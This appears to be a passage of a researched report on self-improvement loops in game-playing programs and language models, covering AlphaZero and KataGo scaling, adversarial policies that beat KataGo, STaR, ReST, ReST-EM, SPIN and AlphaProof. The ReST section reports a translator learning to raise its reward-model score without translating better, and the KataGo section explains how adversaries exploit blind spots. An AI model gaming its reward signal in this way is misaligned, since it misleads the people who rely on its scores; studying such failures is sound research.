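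Progress that follows a power law also appears to level off when plotted against days of training, because each gain of a given size needs ten times as much computation as the last. AlphaGo Zero gained 327 points in the last 19 days of its 40-day run, while its total computation slightly less than doubled. The Hex slope would predict a gain of only about 140 points for that increase. The games differ too much for a precise comparison, but the slowing daily gains were not evidence of a plateau.

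The agents' strength did eventually plateau in both small games. In Connect Four, the trend held until the agents were within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. In Pentago, it held until they approached a benchmark player that used a database of perfect early-game moves. Nobody knows perfect play in chess or full-size Go, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that strength in such games may have no upper bound, depending on the game and on whether draws are possible.

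The networks in AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero may have been too small. Neumann and Gros plotted both against their trend for the best network size, and both fell well below it. If the trend holds for these programs, DeepMind could have got stronger ones from the same computation by training larger networks for fewer steps. However, the trend comes from small, simple networks on much easier games, and applying it to DeepMind's programs means extrapolating over many orders of magnitude.

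A larger network can play worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players move seeds between pits. Strength rose with network size at first, then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger.

The likely cause is the mix of positions in the training data. In most board games, the number of possible positions grows as the game goes on, so any particular late position is rare. Checkers and Oware games instead converge on a fairly small set of endings, so those endings come up often. Neumann and Gros found that networks learn the most frequent positions best, and that in these two games the larger networks improved on the common endings but got worse at early positions that mattered more. This is evidence of a different kind of limit,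 since it shows that a loop can stop improving because it produces the wrong mix of data, even when its verifier is perfect.

### KataGo and the source of its efficiency

KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street. Like AlphaZero, it starts from random play and learns only from its own games. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020), Wu compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, and won about 60% to 64% of the games in three 400-game matches against it.

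KataGo was about 50 times as efficient as ELF by Wu's metric, which counts how often each program ran its network during self-play and weights each run by the network's size. Wu calls the metric crude, and he had to estimate ELF's count from its published games, but comparing GPU-years gives much the same ratio.

To find out what produced the gain, Wu trained KataGo in runs of about two days, each with one component removed, then worked out how much longer training would take to reach the same strength without that component.

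| Component | What it does | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | Searches deeply on some moves and quickly on the rest, so more games finish | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration with pruned targets | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the wasted tries from the training data | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60× |
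| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move too | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who ends up with each point and by how much the winner wins | 1.65× |
| Go-specific features | Tells the network about facts such as which stones a ladder can capture | 1.55× |

Together these factors come to a factor of about 9.1. Wu thinks this understates their effect, because several were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining gap to engineering differences. The last two components rely on knowledge of Go and account for a factor of about 2.6, while the four general ones account for about 3.6.

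Training a network to predict who owns each point at the end of the game helps because a loss alone doesn't identify which part of the board was responsible. Ownership predictions can be checked point by point, so the errors show where the network misjudged the position. This information was always available from the rules of Go, but AlphaZero's training discarded it.

People found all of these improvements, some by reviving ideas from older Go programs. The loop adjusted the network's weights but never changed the training method. The ladder feature also made up for a weakness that self-play had left in other programs. ELF, for example, often mishandled ladders, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). Finding such changes also takes a lot of testing. In the 2026 chess project, Braun tried several plausible optimisations that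 improved one part of the loop without making the whole system stronger.

### Newer networks trained on older games

Self-play has shown no clear ceiling in full-size Go. KataGo's next official run lasted about five months. It passed the 19-day run in 12 to 14 days and finished more than 700 Elo points above it, according to the project's training history. Volunteers have continued the training on their own computers since November 2020, and they had generated 95 million games by mid-2026, according to KataGo's public training site.

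Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the public run also tested whether a successor trained on stored games can surpass the models that produced them. In March 2026, an outside researcher released a strong network trained mostly on the run's public games, using a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). In April, the same researcher released a larger network, trained with some additional data. It became the run's highest-rated network, and the project began using it to generate new games.

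But people chose the larger design and the new optimiser, so the old games account for only part of the gain. The site also rates networks at equal numbers of searches rather than equal computing time, which favours larger, slower networks.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

Elo ratings measure how well a program does against the opponents it has played. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for an opponent that could beat KataGo. They trained a new network, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo, and the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched before each move.

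The first adversary exploited the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass while dead enemy stones were still inside KataGo's territory, so the territory didn't count. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The team then blocked this exploit with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained again.

The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Against KataGo without search, it won all 1,000 games. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 searches per move, which is enough to play much better than any human. Even when KataGo used 10 million searches per move, which can take more than an hour, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

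The adversary beats KataGo, but it is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, so a single rating scale cannot represent all these results. When KataGo lost to the adversary, its estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

One of the authors, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. People have since beaten several other strong Go programs in the same way.

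### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the updated KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 searches per move, still by capturing a ring of stones.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in later KataGo networks and added two of their own. One alternated nine times between training a new attacker and retraining KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can directly relate distant points on the board. New attackers beat all three defences.

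| Defence | Searches per move by the defender | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers won by capturing rings of stones, though the rings differed in shape. A fifth attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, at 512 searches per move, using an unrelated tactic in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

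The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 times per move. Another attacker beat the version of KataGo from the nine-round experiment in 81% of games at 512 searches per move but only 4% at 4,096. Finding new attacks also took about 18 times as much computation as retraining KataGo to defend against them. Training on many more attacks might produce a full defence, but nobody has demonstrated one.

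### Positions that self-play does not reach

The rules of Go are a perfect verifier, but they can only expose mistakes in games that are played. If a network playing itself misjudges large rings, it will rarely build or attack one, so few of its games will expose the error. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, since changing the network design did not remove it, but they can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

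The retrained networks were trained on many rings and still lost to slightly different ones, so a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. They seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea, which human beginners pick up easily. Better coverage of positions would therefore help only as far as the network generalises from them.

The adversary learned through a loop much like AlphaZero's and found the flaw without being shown any examples. So self-generated data can expose such errors if the opponent is different enough. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of players, which may be more robust but would take more computation.

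Another approach is to start the games from unusual positions. Go programs had long failed on problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, because its strange shapes almost never arise in ordinary play. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo's developer describes training the program for a week with about 70% of its games starting from that problem or variations on it. KataGo received the positions but no advice about the best moves. It rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found and proposed three new ones, which changed its evaluation from a win for Black to a win for White. Initial human analysis supported the new moves.

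In both cases, people had to notice where KataGo was weak and choose the positions for it to practise. Such fixes can also be narrow. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a network trained only on 9×9 boards, including on many positions that the main networks had misjudged. It is among the strongest KataGo networks for 9×9, but the page warns against using it on any other board size.

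## STaR and ReST: language models trained on their own correct answers

In Go, the rules determine who won, and a program can use a tree search to find better moves. A language model working on a mathematics problem has neither. The first self-generated data loops for language models used a human-written answer key in place of the rules and plain attempts at the problem in place of the search. The model tries problems with known answers, then trains on the attempts that reached the correct answer. Researchers call this rejection sampling because it rejects every output that fails a test.

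The experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and their scores are low by current standards, but the method has lasted. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats it as central to self-training for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a later and much larger system covered in its own section below, also learns from checked answers.

### How STaR works

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method for training a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Writing out reasoning usually improves accuracy, but few datasets contain it. The method started with thousands of problems with answers, and about ten worked examples to show the model what a rationale (a written chain of reasoning) looks like. Its training loop has five steps.

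1. Attempt. The model sees the worked examples and a new problem, and writes one rationale and one answer.
2. Filter. The rationale stays if its answer matches the key. Nobody checks the reasoning itself.
3. Retry with a hint. If the model failed, it sees the problem again with the correct answer marked, and writes a rationale that leads there. A successful one joins the training data with the hint removed, as if the model had found it unaided.
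4. Retrain. The original model, not the latest one, trains on everything that passed. Further training of this kind, on a small dataset, is known as fine-tuning.
5. Repeat with the new model until accuracy stops rising.

One question, for example, asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. If the model is told that the answer is "grocery cart", it can reason backwards that the answer should be somewhere groceries go before the checkout, and that a cart fits best of the five options.

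Steps 1, 2 and 4 approximate a standard reinforcement learning method. Let x be a problem, y its correct answer, and r̂ and ŷ the rationale and answer that the model M writes. The aim is to maximise the expected number of correct answers, and the direction in which to adjust the model's weights is

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p_M(ŷ, r̂ | x) ],

where the sum runs over the problems and 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct attempt pushes the model towards writing the same thing again. A failed attempt multiplies its term by zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

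Expert Iteration, the algorithm from the Hex experiments, inspired STaR, but STaR's amplifier is much weaker. In Hex, the search found better moves than the network's without outside information about which move was best. In STaR, the improvement comes from an external answer key, which filters the attempts or supplies the hint and stays the same in every round.

### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They first trained it to add numbers of up to five digits, writing out its working digit by digit. Before training, it got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds, its overall accuracy was 89.5%. A version trained on 10,000 sums without written working reached 76.3%. That version also didn't train on its own correct answers, so the 13-point difference combines the effects of both changes.

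Without hints, the model was poor at addition problems of a given length until it had become good at those one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and two-digit accuracy jumped to 32% after a single round. When the team later added longer sums to the training data, the model solved many sums of nine and ten digits, lengths it had never trained on.

The other two tests used ordinary language. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions with five options, like the one about grapes. GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of calculation.

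| Model and method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shown worked examples only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J with STaR, no hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-J with STaR, with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned to answer directly | 73.0% | – |

GPT-3 was about 30 times larger than GPT-J, so the CommonsenseQA result is impressive. That result, too, is a comparison between a model that writes out its reasoning and one that does not. The team ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best results, which may slightly inflate the scores.

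There is some evidence that the reasoning improved as well as the answers. The team asked 20 crowdworkers to rank GPT-J's rationales for questions it had answered correctly both before and after STaR. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to prefer the rationales from after STaR.

On GSM8K, STaR nearly doubled the accuracy of direct fine-tuning but still failed nine problems in ten. Hints, which gave GPT-J the correct answer, added usable rationales for only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37. Being given the answer to a word problem evidently did little to help the model construct the steps that lead to it.

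### Unsolved problems, weak models and lucky guesses

The loop stops when the model can't solve any new training problems, because it gets no training signal from the ones it fails. Hints delay this, but only slightly on GSM8K.

The loop also needs a model that can already reason a little. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition. A Go network can learn even from random play, but bad attempts at a word problem are all wrong and give a model no correct answers to learn from. The starting ability had to come from pre-training on human text.

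A third limit is that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses at random on the rest. With five options, 12 of the 60 guesses in every 100 questions will pass the filter, so 12 of the 52 rationales kept, or 23%, will be unsound. With two options, the share rises to 43%. If the answer can be any number, the share is close to zero. Zelikman and colleagues warned that questions with few possible answers would confound the method, and left open how to filter out the bad reasoning.

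Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, later used STaR to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reason about which of two responses people preferred. Training on its own correct rationales left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 67.4% compared with 67.75% before. When the team also used the wrong rationales, as examples of what to avoid, accuracy rose to 73.9%. Lucky guesses could explain this pattern, because half of all random guesses pass the filter when there are two options, but Mahan and colleagues do not offer this explanation and there may be another.

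STaR may also leave a model overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main baseline, says STaR puts accuracy first and often greatly worsens calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### ReST and its rising threshold

Many tasks have no answer key. A sentence has many good translations, for example, so each one has to be scored for quality. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind built a loop for such tasks. Their verifier was a reward model, a separate network trained on human ratings to score translations.

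ReST has two kinds of step. In a Grow step, the model writes many translations of each sentence, and the reward model scores them all. In an Improve step, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so ReST reuses each batch for several Improve steps. The threshold rises with each one, through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the latest model trains further on a smaller, higher-scoring set. The human translations stay in the training data to keep the model from drifting too far.

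On a German–English benchmark, a model trained only on human translations had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step with no filtering raised this to 71.9, so the model gained little from its own unselected output. Four Improve steps brought it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps reached 83.1.

Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the original model, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model, and their scores were highest after a single Grow step. Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model became less reliable as the translations grew less like those it had been trained to judge. The second round was partly training the translator to raise its reward-model score without translating better. They suggest collecting new human ratings between Grow steps.

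### ReST-EM as expectation-maximisation

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), also from Google DeepMind, returned to tasks with right and wrong answers. Its version, ReST-EM, drops the rising threshold, the human solutions and STaR's hints. The model writes many solutions to each problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the base model trains on the right ones.

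The name comes from expectation-maximisation, an old statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the solution that leads to success. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the current model writes solution y to problem x, and let r(x,y) be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. The expectation step forms a new distribution,

q(y|x) = r(x,y) · p(y|x) / s(x),

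where s(x) is the model's success rate on the problem, the total probability of all its correct solutions. This is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions deleted and the rest scaled up to fill the gap. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, each correct solution becomes 50 times as likely. The maximisation step trains the model to imitate q.

If a model could imitate q perfectly, one round of training would be enough for it to solve every training problem where its initial success rate was above zero. Where the success rate is exactly zero, q does not exist, because correct solutions have no probability to scale up. In practice the model sees only a sample of solutions and imitates them imperfectly, so several rounds can help. Exact steps provably never make the objective worse, but the objective covers only the training problems.

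Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM with several sizes of PaLM 2, then Google's main language model, on competition problems from MATH and introductory programming exercises from APPS.

| | MATH | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 7,500 | 2,342 |
| Solutions sampled per problem in each round | 32 | 64 |
| Verifier | Answer key | Program tests |
| Gain in test accuracy, smaller model | 5.94 points | 5.6 points |
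| Gain in test accuracy, largest model | 6.34 points | 6.4 points |
| After the first round | Small further gains | Accuracy fell in round 2 |

The largest model reached 41.0% on MATH after the second round and 41.9% after the third. To test whether repeating the loop mattered, the team tried a single round with three times as many solutions per problem, which gave 40.3%. Three rounds therefore scored about 1.6 points higher than one round with the same amount of sampling. The difference may be partly noise, since the team lacked the resources to repeat its runs, and in another test a model trained on 4,000 questions did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000.

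Accuracy on the training problems rose linearly with each round, while accuracy on new problems flattened or fell. The likely cause is overfitting, which was worse on APPS, which had about a third as many problems. Unlike AlphaZero, which created new positions in every round by playing, ReST-EM wrote new solutions each time to the same few thousand problems that people had to supply.

### What the model gained

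Singh and colleagues measured pass@k on the largest model and found that ReST-EM raised it at every k they tried, usually with the largest gain at k = 1. When they sampled 64 solutions to each MATH problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 44.02% before training to 48.82% after.

The rise in pass@k suggests that the loop did more than make the model consistent. It doesn't prove that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, since raising a success rate from 1% to 3% would also raise pass@k. The gains were largest on problems the base model already solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Singh and colleagues also note that even after training, the model's first attempt may do much worse than the best of many attempts.

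The skills carried over to some other tests. Training on MATH improved results on GSM8K, and training on APPS improved results on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, though further rounds reversed some of that improvement. The team graded the MATH-trained model by hand on a 2023 Hungarian high school final exam. Among the models compared, only GPT-4 did better. The MATH-trained model lost no significant ability on a varied set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

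### Model-written against human-written solutions

The most surprising result in *Beyond Human Data* is that the model learned more from its own solutions than from human-written ones. The first comparison was uneven because it used up to ten model solutions per problem but only one human solution. The team then compared the two sources using one solution from each for about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once, and training on the model's solutions still gave better results.

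Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's own solutions work better as training data than human-written ones because they resemble what the model would write anyway. A human solution may skip steps the model needs, or use an unfamiliar style that the model then spends its training imitating. If this is right, the advantage does not mean that the model was better at mathematics than people. People also provided the answers that its solutions had to match.

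The team also trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on the largest one's solutions. The smaller model did better than when it was trained on human solutions, even though the human solutions covered more questions. It also did better than when it was trained on its own solutions, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. This is distillation from a strong model to a weak one, the usual direction in industry.

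### Only the data pass between rounds

STaR and ReST-EM both discard the fine-tuned weights after each round and start again from the base model. Any improvement in the third model over the first must therefore come from the solutions it was trained on. ReST-EM used at most ten solutions per problem, so at most 75,000 for MATH and 23,420 for APPS.

ReST keeps training the same weights instead of restarting from the base model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on a smaller PaLM 2 model and found that they did about equally well on APPS, but that restarting gave much better results on HumanEval. Restarting preserved more general ability without hurting performance on the task being trained. Zelikman and colleagues had restarted for a similar reason, to avoid overfitting.

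This is somewhat encouraging for the question of successors, because it shows that a modest amount of text can carry an improvement from one generation to the next. However, each generation started from the same base model, with the same pre-training on human text. Neither project trained a successor in the fuller sense, meaning a stronger base model that learns something from a weaker one's solutions.

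### What sampling cannot reach

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

ReST-EM made 64 attempts at each APPS problem. *HEAL* (2026) describes a larger budget of 30 attempts for most problems and 260 for those solved no more than once in the first 30.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a correct answer in 64 attempts | In 260 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
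|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 99.5% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 23% | 693 |
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.26% | 69,315 |

Rejection sampling works on problems that the model can already sometimes solve, and the average number of samples needed to find a correct solution is inversely proportional to the success rate. At a success rate of 2%, the first round will probably produce a solution that later rounds can build on, but at 0.001%, even quadrupling the number of samples makes almost no practical difference.

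Many problems are too easy or too hard for a model to learn much from. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) measured how often a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters solved each problem in a large dataset. The model solved about 40% of the problems almost every time, so it had little left to learn from them, and it failed another 18% nearly every time. On some of the hard problems, extra attempts mostly repeated the same wrong answer.

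On GSM8K, better pre-training increased the number of problems models answered correctly far more than dozens of rounds of STaR's loop did. After 36 rounds without hints, STaR's GPT-J was training on roughly 1,900 of the 7,473 training problems, or about a quarter. In *LightReasoner* (2025), newer models made a single attempt at each problem and got between 4,000 and 7,000 right, depending on the model.

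The calculation also treats each problem separately, which is too pessimistic when problems share skills, as they did when GPT-J was trained on addition. Each round had about 2,000 two-digit sums, so even a success rate below 1% could yield a few correct answers, and learning from those raised the success rate on the rest. Learning two-digit sums then made three-digit sums possible. A model can improve a lot this way if the problems get harder in small steps. For addition, people provided those steps by choosing sums of every length from one to five digits. Research problems may not get harder so gradually.

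### Hints, mistakes and search

STaR's hints were one attempt to reach harder problems without simply sampling more, but results with them are mixed. Zelikman and colleagues preferred hints to more varied sampling, because varied sampling produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning and made GPT-J perform worse. In early tests with PaLM 2, however, Singh and colleagues found that hints greatly increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. A stronger model probably reaches correct answers through sound reasoning more often, which would make plain sampling safer.

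*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) gives the model its own wrong answers instead. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model tries again with a list of the answers it has given and a warning to avoid them. The list only rules out wrong answers, so the model can't work backwards from the correct one. The method consistently reduced the number of unsolved training problems.

Another option is to bring back the tree search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Feng and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps. A second network estimated how promising each partial solution was.

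| GSM8K accuracy | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the results | 41.4% | 51.9% |
| After training | 47.9% | 56.5% |

Search added 10.5 points. After training, the model kept 6.5 of those points without search, and a new search with both networks updated added another 8.6. Hex and Go showed the same pattern of amplification and distillation, but this run was too short to show how far the pattern could continue.

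Xiang and colleagues propose going further and training a model on the whole search, including the dead ends, so that it learns to explore and backtrack. They argue that textbooks print finished proofs and leave out the failed attempts, so human text rarely shows how people find hard solutions. In principle, a loop could generate this missing material. In their early experiments, teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to revise its wrong solutions improved accuracy by only 2% at best.

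Even a perfect search may produce data that a model cannot use. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites a negative result on procedures that models can carry out but cannot learn from written examples through fine-tuning. More rounds of the loop would not help with such procedures.

### SPIN and the ceiling set by its data

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which uses no verifier. It starts with a model already trained on a dataset of prompts and good responses. The model writes its own response to each prompt. Training then makes the dataset's response more likely and the model's own less likely, relative to the previous version of the model. The new version writes the responses for the next round.

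Chen and colleagues describe SPIN as self-play, with the new model learning to tell the dataset's responses from its predecessor's. But a model beats its predecessor in SPIN by resembling the dataset more closely, whereas a Go program has to play better.

The mathematics makes the difference plain. Under ideal conditions, one round changes the model's distribution from p_t to

p_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) · (p_data(y|x) / p_t(y|x))^(1/λ),

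where p_data is the distribution of responses in the dataset and λ controls how cautious the update is. Suppose that λ is 2, and that the dataset gives some response a probability of 0.4 while the model gives it 0.1. The ratio is 4, its square root is 2, and the response becomes about twice as likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the model already matches the dataset, the ratio is 1 everywhere and nothing changes. Chen and colleagues prove that this match is the loop's stopping point, and they acknowledge that it puts a ceiling on performance.

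STaR and ReST-EM accept any solution that passes the check, including one that no person would have written, so they can find better solutions than those in the human data. People choose the problems and the method of checking solutions in advance.

SPIN still got more out of its data than ordinary training could. Over four rounds, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and finally 63.16. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 57.23. Chen and colleagues took the shrinking gains, from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the last, as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they had also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and increased λ fiftyfold for the last one. Both changes lead to smaller steps, so they may account for some of the plateau.

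Chen and colleagues call the dataset human-annotated, but its dialogues came from OpenAI's models. The fixed target that set the ceiling in this experiment was therefore the output of another, stronger AI system, not humans, and SPIN was partly distilling that output more thoroughly. They suggest getting past the ceiling with a target that changes as the model improves, but they left this for future work.

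## AlphaProof: self-generated proofs checked by computer

STaR and ReST-EM learned from mathematics problems whose answers people had supplied, and a solution with faulty reasoning could still pass if its final answer was right. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, so it rejects faulty reasoning and can check a proof of something nobody has proved before, without a supplied answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems with a proof assistant as its verifier, using a training loop modelled on AlphaZero's.

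### What Lean checks

Most of this work uses the proof assistant Lean. Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data of that type. For example, a proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the reverse order. A part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof by checking that the function has the right type.

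People rarely write these functions directly. They enter commands called tactics, which build the function piece by piece. After each tactic, Lean displays what they may assume and what they still have to prove. Proving a theorem is therefore something like a one-player game, with the display as the board and the tactics as the moves.

Lean is nearly as good a verifier as the rules of Go. The remaining risks are a bug in Lean's kernel and a proof that relies on an extra assumption. In the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report that they checked for extra assumptions by running every finished proof through standard Lean and confirming that it used only Lean's three built-in axioms.

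Lean can also check very long proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This is evidence about proof checking, not about any training loop.

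### Graded problems in place of an opponent

A prover needs problems of the right difficulty, which even a perfect verifier doesn't supply. In Go, the opponent in self-play improves along with the player, so the games stay challenging but winnable. A prover given a statement that is far too hard fails and learns nothing. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) argued that self-play mainly serves to provide a series of problems of suitable difficulty, and that people could provide one instead by collecting statements, without proofs, that range from easy to hard.

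Their model had 774 million parameters and had already trained on web text and on human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's main library. In each round, it searched for proofs of about 25,000 Mathlib statements. The team then retrained the original model on the human proofs plus every proof found so far. After eight rounds, the share of unseen Mathlib theorems it proved in one attempt had risen from 56.3% to 62.6%, and it had generated more than 90% of its training data. The share rose by about two percentage points each time the number of rounds doubled.

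Polu and colleagues tested the effect of graded difficulty using 5,600 computer-generated inequalities at seven levels. The model saw human-style proofs for only 100 easy ones. After expert iteration, it proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level. Without retraining, it proved none of them in the same number of searches. The difference is small, but it suggests that expert iteration helped the model solve problems that it could not solve by sampling alone.

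The approach helped less with competition mathematics. The team wrote 327 textbook exercises in Lean by hand, but the loop proved only 100, which the team took as a sign that the steps in difficulty were too large. On the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, pass@64 rose from 33.6% to 36.6%. The model could rarely chain more than two or three difficult steps. The full run took about 2,000 GPU-days. Polu and colleagues concluded that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to the problem of generating enough suitable statements.

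### Turning a million problems into 80 million statements

AlphaProof got its statements by translation. People have written far more mathematics problems in ordinary language than in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to convert one into the other. The process had three stages:

1. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and for about 50 of them also wrote out their reasoning.
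2. Gemini wrote reasoning for the other translations, which brought the training set to about 7,000 examples.
3. The translator then practised on problems with a known correct translation. A weak version of AlphaProof tried to prove that the new translation was equivalent to the correct one, and successful attempts joined the training data. This is STaR's method with a theorem prover as the verifier, and it expanded the set to about 70,000 examples.

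The finished translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. On 50 olympiad problems, its first translation was correct only 60% of the time. But a wrong translation is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can practice on by trying to prove or disprove it.

### How AlphaProof searches and learns

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It reads the proof state Lean displays, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more are needed to finish the proof. Before the loop began, it trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib.

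A tree search adapted from AlphaZero's serves as the amplifier. It scores a tactic partly by how short the rest of the proof looks. If d is the estimated number of steps left, the score is

Q = γ^(d−1),

where γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic one step from the end would score 1, one 5 steps away 0.66, and one 20 steps away 0.14. Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need proofs. There the search uses 1 − Q instead, which directs it to the part that looks hardest, and it counts the length of the longest branch as the length of the whole proof. Since there is no opponent to reply, the search never has to commit to a move. It keeps a single tree until it finds a proof or runs out of its budget.

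A program called the matchmaker assigns AlphaProof statements and randomly chooses whether it should try to prove or disprove each one. The matchmaker favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only sometimes, and allots more search to those AlphaProof has recently failed to solve. It mostly sets aside statements that AlphaProof always or never proves. In effect, the matchmaker finds the graded series of problems automatically, provided the 80 million statements contain one.

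AlphaProof trains its network on the proofs and disproofs that its search finds, mixed with 10% human proof steps from Mathlib, and discards failed attempts. As in Go, training distilled the results of search into the network. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more search.

The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took even more compute, about 100,000 TPU-days. AlphaZero didn't need this step, because playing the game produced its positions. AlphaProof's scores on unseen benchmarks improved throughout the run. By the end, it had proved or disproved most of its training statements, so a much longer run would probably have needed new ones.

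### Training on variants of one hard problem

When search alone fails on a problem, AlphaProof runs its training loop again on that problem. Gemini writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems, guided by examples from a curated set of 791. The most promising variants become starting points for more, and up to 15 rounds of this produce hundreds of thousands of distinct statements. A copy of the trained network then continues training on these statements and the original problem until it proves the original or the compute budget runs out.

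| Computation per problem | miniF2F (school competitions) | Past olympiad problems | Putnam (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

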